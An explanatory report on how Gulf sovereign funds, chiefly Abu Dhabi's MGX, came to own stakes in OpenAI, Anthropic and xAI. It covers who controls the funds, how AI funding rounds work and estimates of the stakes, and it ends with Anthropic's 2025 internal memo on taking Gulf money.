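# Gulf Sovereign Investment in Frontier AI Labs and the Influence It Could Buy

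## The Gulf funds, the people who control them, and how AI labs raise money

Since 2024, the Persian Gulf monarchies have become major shareholders in frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They buy mostly through sovereign funds, which are investment funds that a state or its ruling family owns or controls. The labs are mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which merged into his rocket company SpaceX in 2026. The most active buyer is MGX, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). MGX has bought shares in all three labs, and funds from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Oman have bought shares in one or more of them.

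The influence such a stake gives an investor depends partly on who controls the investor and partly on the terms of its contract with the lab.

### MGX

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), and the firm is working towards more than $100 billion in assets. The emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, a government body, announced the company in March 2024. TRENDS MENA's *Abu Dhabi launches technology investment company MGX* listed the founding partners as Mubadala, a $385 billion sovereign fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds AI systems and data centers.

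MGX's founding partners are Mubadala, which the Abu Dhabi government wholly owns, and G42, which has private shareholders. MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* notes that the American private equity firm Silver Lake holds a minority stake in G42. Microsoft bought another minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024. Mubadala has also been an investor in G42 since 2020, before the two founded MGX.

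Control is easier to describe than ownership, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both MGX and G42. His brother, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, is president of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi. Tahnoon is the emirate's deputy ruler and the country's national security adviser. He still held both posts in October 2026, when The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) reported that he had discussed possible collaboration with the American investor. He led an MGX board meeting the same month, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026). Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) lists other institutions in his portfolio, including the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign fund; First Abu Dhabi Bank; and the conglomerate International Holding Company.

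The rest of MGX's board comes from the same circle. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting* names six people, including Tahnoon. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the vice-chairman, runs Mubadala and sits on G42's board. Peng Xiao is G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, an American lawyer, has been its general counsel. Jassem Al Zaabi has headed the emirate's finance department, and Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi is MGX's chief executive. Four of the six have held senior posts at G42, which would gain commercially from a close relationship with any of the labs.

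MGX's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so no separate institution stands between the fund and the country's security services at the top. Lab executives who refuse him something as chairman are also refusing the national security adviser. This overlap does not establish that the security services learn whatever MGX learns.

### The $49 billion fund

On July 1, 2026, MGX announced that it had raised $49 billion for its first fund, MGX Fund I, against a target of $45 billion. The fund had already invested in 14 companies, A. Sreenivasa Reddy reported in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad. It dates to May 2024, according to its entry, *MGX Fund I LP*, in the public register of ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone.

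MGX described the investors only as institutions and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Citing Bloomberg, Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, identified them as regional sovereign funds, global pension funds and other large institutions. Dina took the fundraising as a sign that MGX now looks less like a Gulf sovereign fund and more like a global asset manager. That fairly describes where the money comes from, but "regional sovereign funds" could well include other arms of the Abu Dhabi government, and MGX has not said how much each group put in.

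The fund is a limited partnership, so its outside investors, called limited partners, provide money but leave the choice and handling of investments to the manager, an MGX company. A Canadian pension fund with money in such a vehicle would share in the profit from a lab's shares but would not normally vote them. Outside money therefore increases the amount that Sheikh Tahnoon's firm can invest without reducing its say in decisions.

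MGX allocates about 70% of its capital to North America and the rest to the UAE, Western Europe and parts of the Asia-Pacific region, according to PYMNTS's *MGX Pursues AI Infrastructure Investments With $49 Billion Fund*. Al Idrissi had told American executives in April 2025 that 70 to 80% would go into projects in the United States. UAE Preferred's *MGX to Invest Up to 80% of Portfolio Into US Projects* (2025) presented that plan as part of the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Unlike an ordinary asset manager, MGX is helping to fulfil a national pledge, so its regional split serves the UAE's foreign policy even if it chooses each company on its commercial merits.

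### Mubadala and the other funds

Mubadala has the best-documented governance of the group. The fund measured itself against a voluntary code for sovereign funds in its *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2022). It reported that the ruler of Abu Dhabi appoints its managing director and every board member by decree, and that a government council supervises its overall strategy. It also said it invests "independently and with autonomy" and makes investment decisions solely on economic grounds.

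Mubadala's investment committee consists of its own executives, who may go for years without an instruction from the palace, but the ruler can replace the board that sets their guidelines. The fund also treats its overlap with government as an advantage. When its chairman also headed the emirate's cabinet, Mubadala said that such shared memberships keep its investments in line with the emirate's economic policy. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, also chairs the agency that gives the UAE's president strategic policy advice and serves as presidential envoy to China, according to Milken Institute's *Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*.

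Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund is even closer to the country's ruler. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the country day to day, chairs the fund, which manages more than $900 billion. In May 2025 he launched Humain, an AI company the fund set up to build data centers and models, and became its chairman. Humain later invested in xAI.

Kingdom Holding, another Saudi investor in xAI, trades on the Saudi stock exchange. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a billionaire member of the royal family, owns most of it, and the state's Public Investment Fund bought about 17% in 2022. The company's formal independence from the crown prince deserves little weight, because Saudi authorities held Alwaleed in a Riyadh hotel for almost three months in 2017 and 2018, during what the government called an anti-corruption campaign.

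The Qatar Investment Authority, which manages roughly half a trillion dollars, has invested in Anthropic and xAI. The emir appoints the fund's board and chairs the council that oversees the fund. In 2025 the fund's chairman was the governor of the central bank, a member of the ruling Al Thani family. The Oman Investment Authority, which bought into xAI in 2024, is much smaller. The sultan created it by decree in 2020 and appoints its president.

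Kuwait comes closest to separating its fund from royal control. The finance minister chairs the Kuwait Investment Authority, and a 1982 law reserves some board seats for people who hold no public office. Elected legislators could also question ministers about the fund until the emir suspended parliament in May 2024. Kuwait has invested in AI mainly through infrastructure. In 2025, BlackRock announced that the Authority had joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a data-center investment group that includes MGX and Microsoft.

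### Why the money is contested

None of these countries lets voters choose who governs. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar ban political parties. The UAE's federal assembly has 40 members, half appointed by the rulers of the emirates, and it can only advise. The American organization Freedom House rated all five countries "Not Free" in its 2025 survey.

Critics of the UAE government face prison. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court convicted dozens of Emirati dissidents and human rights defenders in a mass trial and gave most of them life sentences. One defendant, the activist Ahmed Mansoor, was already serving ten years for his social media posts. In 2025 Reporters Without Borders ranked both the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the bottom fifth of 180 countries for press freedom. The Saudi case best known to foreign investors is the 2018 killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. American intelligence agencies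 concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman approved the operation to capture or kill him. The crown prince denies ordering it.

For an AI lab, the surveillance record matters most because it concerns how Emirati officials and companies have used technology. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that ToTok, a free messaging and calling app with millions of downloads, was a spying tool for the UAE government. The newspaper cited American officials who knew of a classified assessment. People in the UAE, where the authorities blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype, installed ToTok willingly and gave it access to their contacts, location, microphone and camera, so no hacking was needed. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores, and one of its founders denied any spying.

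G42 links the app to the present investors. The Associated Press found company records that listed G42 as sole shareholder of the firm behind the app. Peng Xiao, now on MGX's board, previously ran a subsidiary of DarkMatter, the Emirati cybersecurity company that the Times linked to ToTok. The central claim rests on unnamed officials and an unpublished assessment, and no court has tested it. The shareholder record is firmer evidence. If the claim is right, a company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon owned a product that passed private conversations to the state. That bears on how far to trust G42 and its sister companies with sensitive data, though it does not show that anyone has misused a stake in an AI lab.

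*Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's argument that democracies must lead in AI with the company's part-ownership by what Biddle calls "a repressive and authoritarian monarchy." This charge of inconsistency would apply even if the owners never asked for anything, so it is separate from the question of whether they have influence. Anthropic's chief executive had conceded some of the discomfort in a 2025 memo to staff.

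### How a lab raises money

A private company raises money in funding rounds. In each round it creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at an agreed price. The lead investor usually negotiates the price and main terms, and the others mostly accept them. The headline valuation is normally the post-money valuation, the value assigned to the whole company just after the round, including the new cash.

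In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, in a round that MGX helped lead. The investors in that round together got 30/380 of the company, or about 7.9%. This diluted existing holders, so a 1% stake became 350/380 of 1%, or 0.92%. A few months later Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and the same stake fell to about 0.86% if its owner bought nothing more. Over the two rounds, the stake's value rose from $3.5 billion to about $8.3 billion. (These figures treat both valuations as post-money and ignore other new shares.) An investor that wants to keep its percentage has to keep buying shares, and MGX has often bought more. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, counted five follow-on investments by MGX in OpenAI alone.

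Investors can also buy shares in a secondary purchase, where the money goes to an existing holder, such as an employee or an early backer, instead of the company. Mubadala acquired a stake in Anthropic this way in 2024, when one of the fund's companies bought shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A secondary buyer owns as much as any other holder of the same shares, but the lab has less reason to be grateful because it received no money.

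A lab can sell much of its equity without giving up voting control, because a shareholder's portion of the profits can differ from their portion of the votes. Companies often issue several classes of shares, and a class may carry ten votes a share, one vote or none. Suppose founders own 10% of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares. For every 100 shares, the founders cast 100 votes and the others cast 90, so the founders have a majority with a tenth of the equity.

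Large investors in private companies often negotiate rights on top of their shares. A board seat carries a vote on major decisions, such as budgets and the choice of chief executive, and a legal duty to act in the company's interest. A board observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but has no vote. Information rights entitle the holder to financial accounts and sometimes to more. Protective provisions let a class of investors block listed actions, such as a sale of the company or the creation of shares that rank above theirs, even if those investors hold few votes. Some investors also get the right to join later funding rounds in proportion to what they own.

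These private terms usually lapse when a company lists on a stock exchange. After that, most shareholders have the same public information and whatever votes their class carries. This matters because SpaceX, which includes xAI, went public in 2026, and Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq in November. Varghese reported that MGX bought more shares in Anthropic's offering and had a paper gain of about $20 billion. OpenAI had not yet listed at that point, so private contract terms matter more there.

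### Why training costs favor very large investors

A lab has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity, then spend months on training, before a new model earns anything. Each generation has cost more than the one before, so even a lab with fast-growing revenue needs outside cash to fund the next one.

AI labs now raise more money than ordinary venture capital funds can supply. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in 2026. AI companies together raised $416.6 billion in the first half of the year, nearly double the total for all of 2025, and most of it went to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNBC figures relayed by PYMNTS. A venture fund with $2 billion to spread over thirty startups could supply only a tiny share of a round as large as OpenAI's. The investors large enough to supply a significant share are big technology companies, the largest asset managers and pension funds,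 and sovereign funds. Gulf funds hold a large part of the world's sovereign wealth. The consultancy EY calculates that funds in the Middle East and North Africa hold over 40% of the world's sovereign-fund assets. Many of these funds also answer to a single decision-maker, who can approve a multibillion-dollar purchase quickly.

Still, the size of these rounds limits any one fund's importance. MGX's entire $49 billion fund would not have covered Anthropic's $65 billion round. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that MGX plans to spend up to $10 billion a year for the next few years. That $10 billion would have supplied about 8% of OpenAI's round. Losing MGX partway through a round would hurt a lab, but would not by itself cause the round to fail.

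### What an investor might gain

People who argue about Gulf influence often mean different things by "influence". An investor in a lab might get votes, access, bargaining power or goodwill, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

Votes, meaning the formal power to decide, include shareholder votes, board seats and the vetoes in protective provisions. They are the easiest form of influence to check because they are recorded in charters, contracts and, for a listed company, public filings. A lab can also withhold them by selling shares that carry none of these powers.

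Access means being able to learn or obtain things that outsiders cannot, such as financial accounts under an information right, a board paper on an unreleased model, or early use of the model itself. It does not have to come from owning shares. A lab's customer or data-center partner may see more than a shareholder does, and G42 and MGX can be both partners and investors.

Bargaining power, or leverage, is an investor's ability to change what a lab does because the lab would lose something by refusing. It comes from what the investor can still withhold, such as money for the next round, electricity, a building or permission to operate in the country. The size of a fund's stake is therefore a bad measure of its leverage. A fund can have plenty of leverage without votes or private information, and very little even with a board seat if the lab no longer needs its money.

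Goodwill can give an investor influence without a threat or a request, so it leaves few records. Executives who have taken a fund's money, visited its offices and come to like its managers may return its calls faster, offer it a better deal, or leave a critical sentence out of a policy paper. Most of this is ordinary business courtesy, but some of it might amount to political favor. A contract that denies an investor votes and information does not prevent goodwill.

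## Working out how much of each lab the funds own

An AI lab usually names the main investors in a funding round but not how much each one paid, and the Gulf funds seldom disclose the amounts themselves. Outsiders therefore know about most of the funds' purchases but know the size of only a few.

| Lab | Date | Gulf investor | Deal | Valuation | Investor's own amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
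| OpenAI | Oct 2024 | MGX | $6.6bn round | $157bn | Undisclosed | Press reports |
| OpenAI | Mar 2025 | MGX | $40bn round | $300bn | Undisclosed | Press reports |
| OpenAI | Oct 2025 | MGX | $6.6bn secondary purchase | $500bn | Undisclosed | Press reports |
| OpenAI | Mar 2026 | MGX (co-lead) | $122bn round | $852bn | Undisclosed | Abu Dhabi government statement |
| xAI | May 2024 | Kingdom Holding | $6bn round | $24bn | Undisclosed | Lab's announcement |
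| xAI | Dec 2024 | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding | $6bn round | About $50bn | Undisclosed | Lab's announcement; valuation from press |
| xAI | Jan 2026 | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | $20bn round | About $230bn | Undisclosed | Lab's announcement; valuation from press |
| xAI | Feb 2026 | Humain | Same $20bn round | About $230bn | $3bn | Investor's announcement |
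| Anthropic | Mar 2024 | A Mubadala company | $884m secondary purchase from FTX | About $18bn | Nearly $500m | Court filing |
| Anthropic | Sept 2025 | Qatar Investment Authority | $13bn round | $183bn | Undisclosed | Lab's announcement |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | MGX (co-lead), Qatar Investment Authority | $30bn round | $380bn | MGX: "hundreds of millions" | Lab's announcement; amount from unnamed people |
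| Anthropic | May 2026 | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority | $65bn round | $965bn | Undisclosed | Lab's announcement for MGX; press for Qatar |
| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | MGX | $93.5bn stock market listing | About $1.5tn | Undisclosed | Press report |

A lab's announcement is good evidence that a fund bought shares, but it doesn't show how many. The court filing is the most reliable entry because it records the number of shares and the price. For most of the other rows, the size of the stake can only be estimated.

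### From dollars to a percentage

When an investor's payment is known, its stake is that payment divided by the lab's post-money valuation. An investor that put $1 billion into Anthropic at a $380 billion valuation got about 0.26% of the company. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the same amount bought 0.12%.

Companies normally quote these valuations on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that employees, lenders and others have a right to receive later. Anthropic's listing lets us compare that total with the number of shares that exist today. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reported from the final prospectus that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of the company, which means about 13.3 billion shares exist. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at the listing price of $83 implies about 18 billion. Part of the difference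 comes from Amazon, which also holds notes, a kind of loan, that could convert into another 1.54 billion shares.

The choice of share count changes the calculated stake by about a third. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put Anthropic's value at around $1.1 trillion on November 20. A day later, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) put it at $1.6 trillion on a fully diluted basis. The share price barely differed between the two, so the gap comes mostly from the number of shares counted. Menlo Ventures, an American venture firm, held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing price, which was either 2.3% or 1.7% of the company, depending on the count.

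The division also assumes that the investor paid the headline price, but some investors pay less. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a funding data page from a private-share marketplace, breaks the $65 billion round of May 2026 into four parts. Investors paid $59.5 billion for about 101 million shares at $589.01 each. The other $5.5 billion bought 163 million shares at either $50.48 or $20.93. Those two prices also appear in Anthropic's earlier rounds, so the cheaper shares probably came from older agreements converting into stock. A dollar at the lowest price bought 28 times as many shares as a dollar at the headline price. Nothing suggests that MGX or Qatar got such terms, and the estimates here assume that they paid the full price.

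### OpenAI

MGX is the main Gulf sovereign investor in OpenAI. It bought into the October 2024 round within a year of its launch. Combs's *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* describes a "major investment" at the $300 billion valuation, along with large secondary purchases. In March 2026, MGX co-led the $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI* (2026), which cites the Abu Dhabi Media Office.

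An initial purchase and five follow-ons make six transactions, but the table lists only four. The missing two may be later instalments of a round already in the table, or further purchases from employees. Either way, the table, which was built from press coverage, misses about a third of MGX's transactions in OpenAI, even though OpenAI is the best-known AI company in the world.

MGX's March 2026 purchase does have an upper limit. OpenAI had announced in February that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, would together provide $110 billion. That left about $12 billion for everyone else, including several other co-leads and more than $3 billion from individuals. The full $12 billion would have bought 1.4% of OpenAI. MGX would have had to spend $8.5 billion, more than two-thirds of what was left, to get 1% in this round, so it very probably got less.

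MGX's older OpenAI shares could easily make up more of its stake than its newer ones. A billion dollars at the 2024 valuation bought 0.64% of the company, over five times what it bought in March 2026, though later rounds have diluted that. The 2024 investors also received interests that became ordinary equity only when OpenAI restructured a year later, so dividing investment by valuation gives a rougher estimate for them. MGX has not reported a gain on OpenAI as it did for Anthropic, and OpenAI has no public share price to check one against. The available evidence is consistent with a total stake of 1% or 2%, but also with a smaller one. These percentages predate OpenAI's autumn 2026 round.

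### xAI and what its shares became

Gulf investors acquired stakes in xAI through its funding rounds and through Twitter. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Prince Alwaleed and Kingdom Holding kept about 35 million Twitter shares, worth $1.9 billion at the purchase price, instead of taking cash. The Qatar Investment Authority put in $375 million. Musk renamed the company X and merged it with xAI in March 2025, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. The merger gave X's investors a stake in xAI whether or not they had joined its funding rounds.

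The funding rounds added to those holdings. Kingdom Holding joined the May 2024 round, and MGX and the Qatari and Omani funds invested that December. For the round that closed in January 2026, Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) listed Qatar and MGX among the investors and noted that xAI did not disclose how much each investor contributed or how the total was split between debt and equity. Lenders own no shares, so if a large part of the $20 billion was debt, dividing a fund's contribution by the valuation could exaggerate its stake.

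In February 2026 SpaceX absorbed xAI. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company, and 1% of xAI turned into 0.2% of SpaceX. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, is the easiest case to follow because it announced its amount:

- Its $3 billion at a valuation of about $230 billion bought 1.3% of xAI.
- The merger turned that into about 0.26% of SpaceX, worth roughly $3.3 billion at the merger price.
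- SpaceX's listing in June diluted it slightly, to about 0.25%.

Humain therefore went from holding a noticeable minority stake in an AI lab to holding a very small stake in a company that mostly launches rockets and sells satellite internet. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts the amount raised in SpaceX's listing at $75 billion and the company's valuation at $1.765 trillion, which would make Humain's shares worth about $4.4 billion.

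The merger also converted the xAI shares held by Kingdom Holding and Prince Alwaleed into SpaceX shares. Part of that stake originated in an investment in Twitter. Calculating the stake's size would require knowing how many xAI shares they held before the merger, which cannot be determined from the valuations alone.

It is also hard to say what Gulf investors bought in the June listing itself. Varghese reported that MGX's directors discussed the firm's SpaceX investment after the offering, but that account does not separate newly bought shares from those MGX received for its xAI stake. Even a reported order would be weak evidence of a holding, because investors in a popular listing ask for more shares than they expect to get and the banks cut the orders back. Bloomberg reported that orders for Anthropic's listing came to nearly seven times the shares on offer. If the banks had cut everyone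 equally, a fund that asked for $7 billion of stock would have received about $1 billion.

### Qatar's stake in Anthropic

The Qatar Investment Authority was the first Gulf sovereign fund that Anthropic publicly accepted as an investor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that the lab named it a "significant" investor in the September 2025 round. Anthropic used the same description in a February 2026 release, which UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026) reprinted. Qatar invested again in May, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. GIC (2026), a Singaporean sovereign fund that co-led the May round, published the announcement, which listed MGX but not Qatar among the significant investors. Qatar's contribution was probably modest for that round.

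None of this shows how much Qatar invested. For example, a $500 million investment in September 2025 would have bought 0.27% of Anthropic, and that stake would have been worth about $3.4 billion after the first day of trading. Qatar's actual investment could be several times larger or smaller.

### MGX's $20 billion gain

MGX's paper gain of about $20 billion is a better clue to the size of its stake. An MGX spokesperson gave Bloomberg that figure, based on the closing price of $97.17 on November 19, 2026, Anthropic's first day on Nasdaq. The figure is MGX's own and has no breakdown, but it narrows the range of how many shares MGX could own.

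A gain is the number of shares multiplied by the difference between today's price and the average price paid. Turned around:

shares = gain ÷ (current price − average cost)

To show a $20 billion gain, MGX must hold a stake worth at least $20 billion, because the stake's value is the gain plus what MGX paid. If MGX had paid nothing, it would need 206 million shares, and any positive cost means it holds more.

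Testing realistic costs requires converting the older prices, because Anthropic split each share into ten before the listing. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) valued 44.54 million pre-split shares at $43.28 billion. At $97.17 each, that is 445 million shares, ten times as many. The February 2026 price of $259.14 on Forge's list is therefore $25.91 in today's shares, and the May price of $589.01 is $58.90. The percentages below use about 13.25 billion existing shares, from the prospectus figures, and 18 billion fully diluted.

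| Average cost per share | Shares needed | Value at $97.17 | Total spent | Share of existing stock | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 (FTX sale, 2024) | 212 million | $20.6bn | $0.6bn | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| $10.00 | 229 million | $22.3bn | $2.3bn | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| $20.00 | 259 million | $25.2bn | $5.2bn | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| $25.91 (Feb 2026 round) | 281 million | $27.3bn | $7.3bn | 2.1% | 1.6% |
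| $58.90 (May 2026 round) | 523 million | $50.8bn | $30.8bn | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| $83.00 (listing) | 1,411 million | $137bn | $117bn | 10.7% | 7.8% |

The bottom row is impossible because MGX would have needed more shares than investors bought in the whole public offering, which Anthropic (2026) announced was 1.127 billion. Seven technology companies bought another 313 million shares privately at the same price, but none was a Gulf investor. An average cost of $58.90 is hardly more believable, since MGX would have had to spend $30.8 billion, or 63% of its first fund.

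Even the February price looks too high. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that MGX would provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". To gain $20 billion by investing only at that round's price, MGX would have had to put in $7.3 billion, about a quarter of everything Anthropic raised. An investment of $900 million, the top of the reported range, would have gained about $2.5 billion.

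Both reports can be true only if MGX holds a large block of much cheaper shares from before 2026.

### Where the cheap shares came from

The same Bloomberg report described MGX's February investment as "adding to its commitment", and Varghese wrote that MGX already had a stake when it co-led the round. Much of the press had missed the earlier stake. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM wrote that month that Qatar had been Anthropic's only known Middle Eastern backer until then.

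Mubadala bought Anthropic shares from FTX in March 2024 through its company ATIC Third International Investment Company, the largest buyer in the sale. ATIC agreed to buy 16,664,167 shares, according to CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* put the price at nearly $500 million, or $30 a share before the split.

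MGX launched that same month, so it could hardly have bid. But within about a year, in its results for 2024, Mubadala said that MGX had "invested in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, and Databricks", a line that The National (2025) repeated. In July 2025 the Financial Times described the FTX buyer as an Abu Dhabi fund linked to MGX, according to a summary by CryptoRank. Most likely, the FTX shares passed to MGX or MGX counts them as its own, but this is an inference, because none of these accounts describes a transfer.

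The arithmetic strongly supports this. Adjusted for the split, the ATIC block is 166.6 million shares that cost $3 each. At $97.17 a share, they were worth $16.2 billion, a gain of $15.7 billion. That is more than three-quarters of the gain MGX reported, and it comes from one purchase made before MGX dealt with Anthropic as a direct investor.

About $4.3 billion of gain then has to come from the purchases of 2026. At the first-day close, each dollar from the February round had earned $2.75, each dollar from May $0.65, and each dollar from the listing $0.17. Several combinations fit:

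- If MGX invested $900 million in February, then $2.5 billion in May and $1 billion in the listing would complete the total. It would own about 256 million shares.
- If it invested only $300 million in February, it would have needed about $5.1 billion in May and $1 billion in the listing, for about 277 million shares.
- If the February payment grew to $1.4 billion before the round closed, $500 million in each of the later two would be enough, for about 235 million shares.

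The last case deserves some weight because Bloomberg's report came out two days before the announcement, when the round was expected to exceed $20 billion, and Anthropic ended up raising $30 billion. MGX was also named as a co-lead, but $900 million would have been just 3% of the round. Either MGX invested more than the early report suggested, or it was named a co-lead for some reason other than the size of its investment.

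Across the three cases, MGX owned about 1.8 to 2.1% of Anthropic's existing shares, or 1.3 to 1.5% on a fully diluted basis. The stake was worth $23 billion to $27 billion at the first-day close. Dividing "hundreds of millions" by $380 billion would have given 0.24% at most. That method was sound for the one purchase it measured, but most of the stake came from another.

The estimate could be wrong in two ways. MGX may have paid Mubadala more than $3 a share for the block, in which case its gain would be smaller and it would own more shares than estimated. This would make little difference if the transfer took place in 2024, because even at about $5.60 a share, the equivalent of what Amazon paid for some of its shares that November, the gain on the block falls by only $0.4 billion. More importantly, Mubadala may have kept the block and MGX may have acquired other early shares. Abu Dhabi would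 then own at least 372 million shares through the two firms, or 2.8% of those in existence.

The size of the gain also depends on when it is measured. The shares fell 8.5% to $88.91 on their second day, which cut MGX's profit by roughly $2 billion.

MGX's stake is large for a financial investor. *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Jiemian (界面), relayed a report that MGX's paper gain from the IPO would make it one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic partners. At the listing price, MGX's shares were worth about $20 billion to $23 billion, compared with about $25 billion each for the venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed and about $10 billion for Bessemer. But Amazon owns at least seven times as many shares as MGX, and Google owns more than six times as many.

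### What the public record leaves out

Secondary purchases are the easiest to miss. A lab selling new shares has reasons to advertise who bought them, but when an employee or early backer sells, neither side has to announce anything. The FTX sale came to light because a bankruptcy court had to approve it. Even then, some of the press overlooked the buyer, whose name mentioned neither Mubadala nor Abu Dhabi, for almost two years. If an ordinary venture fund had sold the same shares, there might be no public record of the purchase that produced most of MGX's gain.

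Pooled vehicles also hide owners. When an investor puts money into a fund that buys shares in a lab, the lab's list of shareholders shows the fund's name instead of the investor's. Hussain Sajwani, a private investor who chairs the Dubai property group DAMAC, holds part of his Anthropic stake this way. He bought about 1.67 million of the FTX shares for $50 million. According to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*, Forbes estimated his whole stake at $1.9 billion, with about a quarter of it held through a Lightspeed fund. Sajwani, who has discussed the holding on television, put it at $3 billion, over a billion dollars more.

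Gulf sovereign funds have invested in American venture and private equity funds for decades, so they indirectly own some of the stock held in those firms' names. Conversely, Dina reported that MGX's own fund was already investing outsiders' money in OpenAI and xAI, so part of what MGX appears to own belongs financially to others. Counting everything MGX controls makes sense for judging influence, but it overstates how much richer Abu Dhabi has become.

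A stock market listing may not reveal how much of a lab a fund owns. American rules require a company to name only the holders of more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, which leaves at most about 9.5 billion voting shares. A 5% holding of those could be worth as much as $46 billion at the first-day closing price. MGX could own nearly twice as much as it probably does without Anthropic having to name it.

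Quarterly filings have a much lower threshold. Investment managers subject to the American rules that hold at least $100 million of listed American shares must report their positions within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Mubadala and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund already file these reports. The first reports to cover Anthropic are due in mid-February 2027, and one from Mubadala or MGX could show which of them holds the FTX shares. The reports will not cover OpenAI while it remains private.

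## Weighing whether to take the money: Anthropic's 2025 memo

In the 2024 sale of FTX's Anthropic shares, which probably produced most of MGX's gain, Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia as an owner but let in Abu Dhabi. This was the first time it is known to have chosen between Gulf states. Sixteen months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek Gulf money itself and explained why, in a message that soon leaked. No other frontier lab's leader has given so full a public account of the arguments for and against taking it.

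### The Saudi refusal and the FTX shares

Before it collapsed, FTX paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic, and FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the stake to repay customers. In March 2024 CNBC reported, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. One source said that Anthropic executives had cited national security, according to The Block. Anthropic did not plan to challenge purchases by other sovereign funds, including Mubadala, which was already considering one, according to CryptoRank.

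Anthropic's founders had the right to reject buyers but took no part in the fundraising, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. They accepted Mubadala, which became the largest buyer, by not using that right.

Refusing Saudi buyers cost Anthropic no money, because the proceeds went to FTX's estate whoever bought the shares. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would turn down money it wanted for itself. Allowing Mubadala to buy shares brought Anthropic no money either, so Amodei's later case for Gulf investment, which rests on what the capital pays for, does not justify that purchase. The best defense of the purchase is probably that blocking the largest buyer could have lowered the price and left FTX's customers with less.

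Benedict Evans (2025), a technology analyst, later described Anthropic as having ruled out Gulf money on human rights grounds. But a human rights objection to Saudi Arabia would also have applied to Abu Dhabi, since both jail critics and neither holds free elections. A national security objection could distinguish between them. GZERO Media pointed out at the time of the refusal that G42 had recently cut its ties with China, while no Saudi firm had yet had to choose between Chinese and American partners. That may explain why Anthropic treated them differently, but the company has not published an explanation.

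### What Amodei told his staff

Amodei posted his message on Slack in July 2025. Kylie Robison of WIRED obtained it and published extracts in *Leaked Memo* (2025), the source for later accounts. The message named the UAE and Qatar as places where Anthropic would seek investment, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

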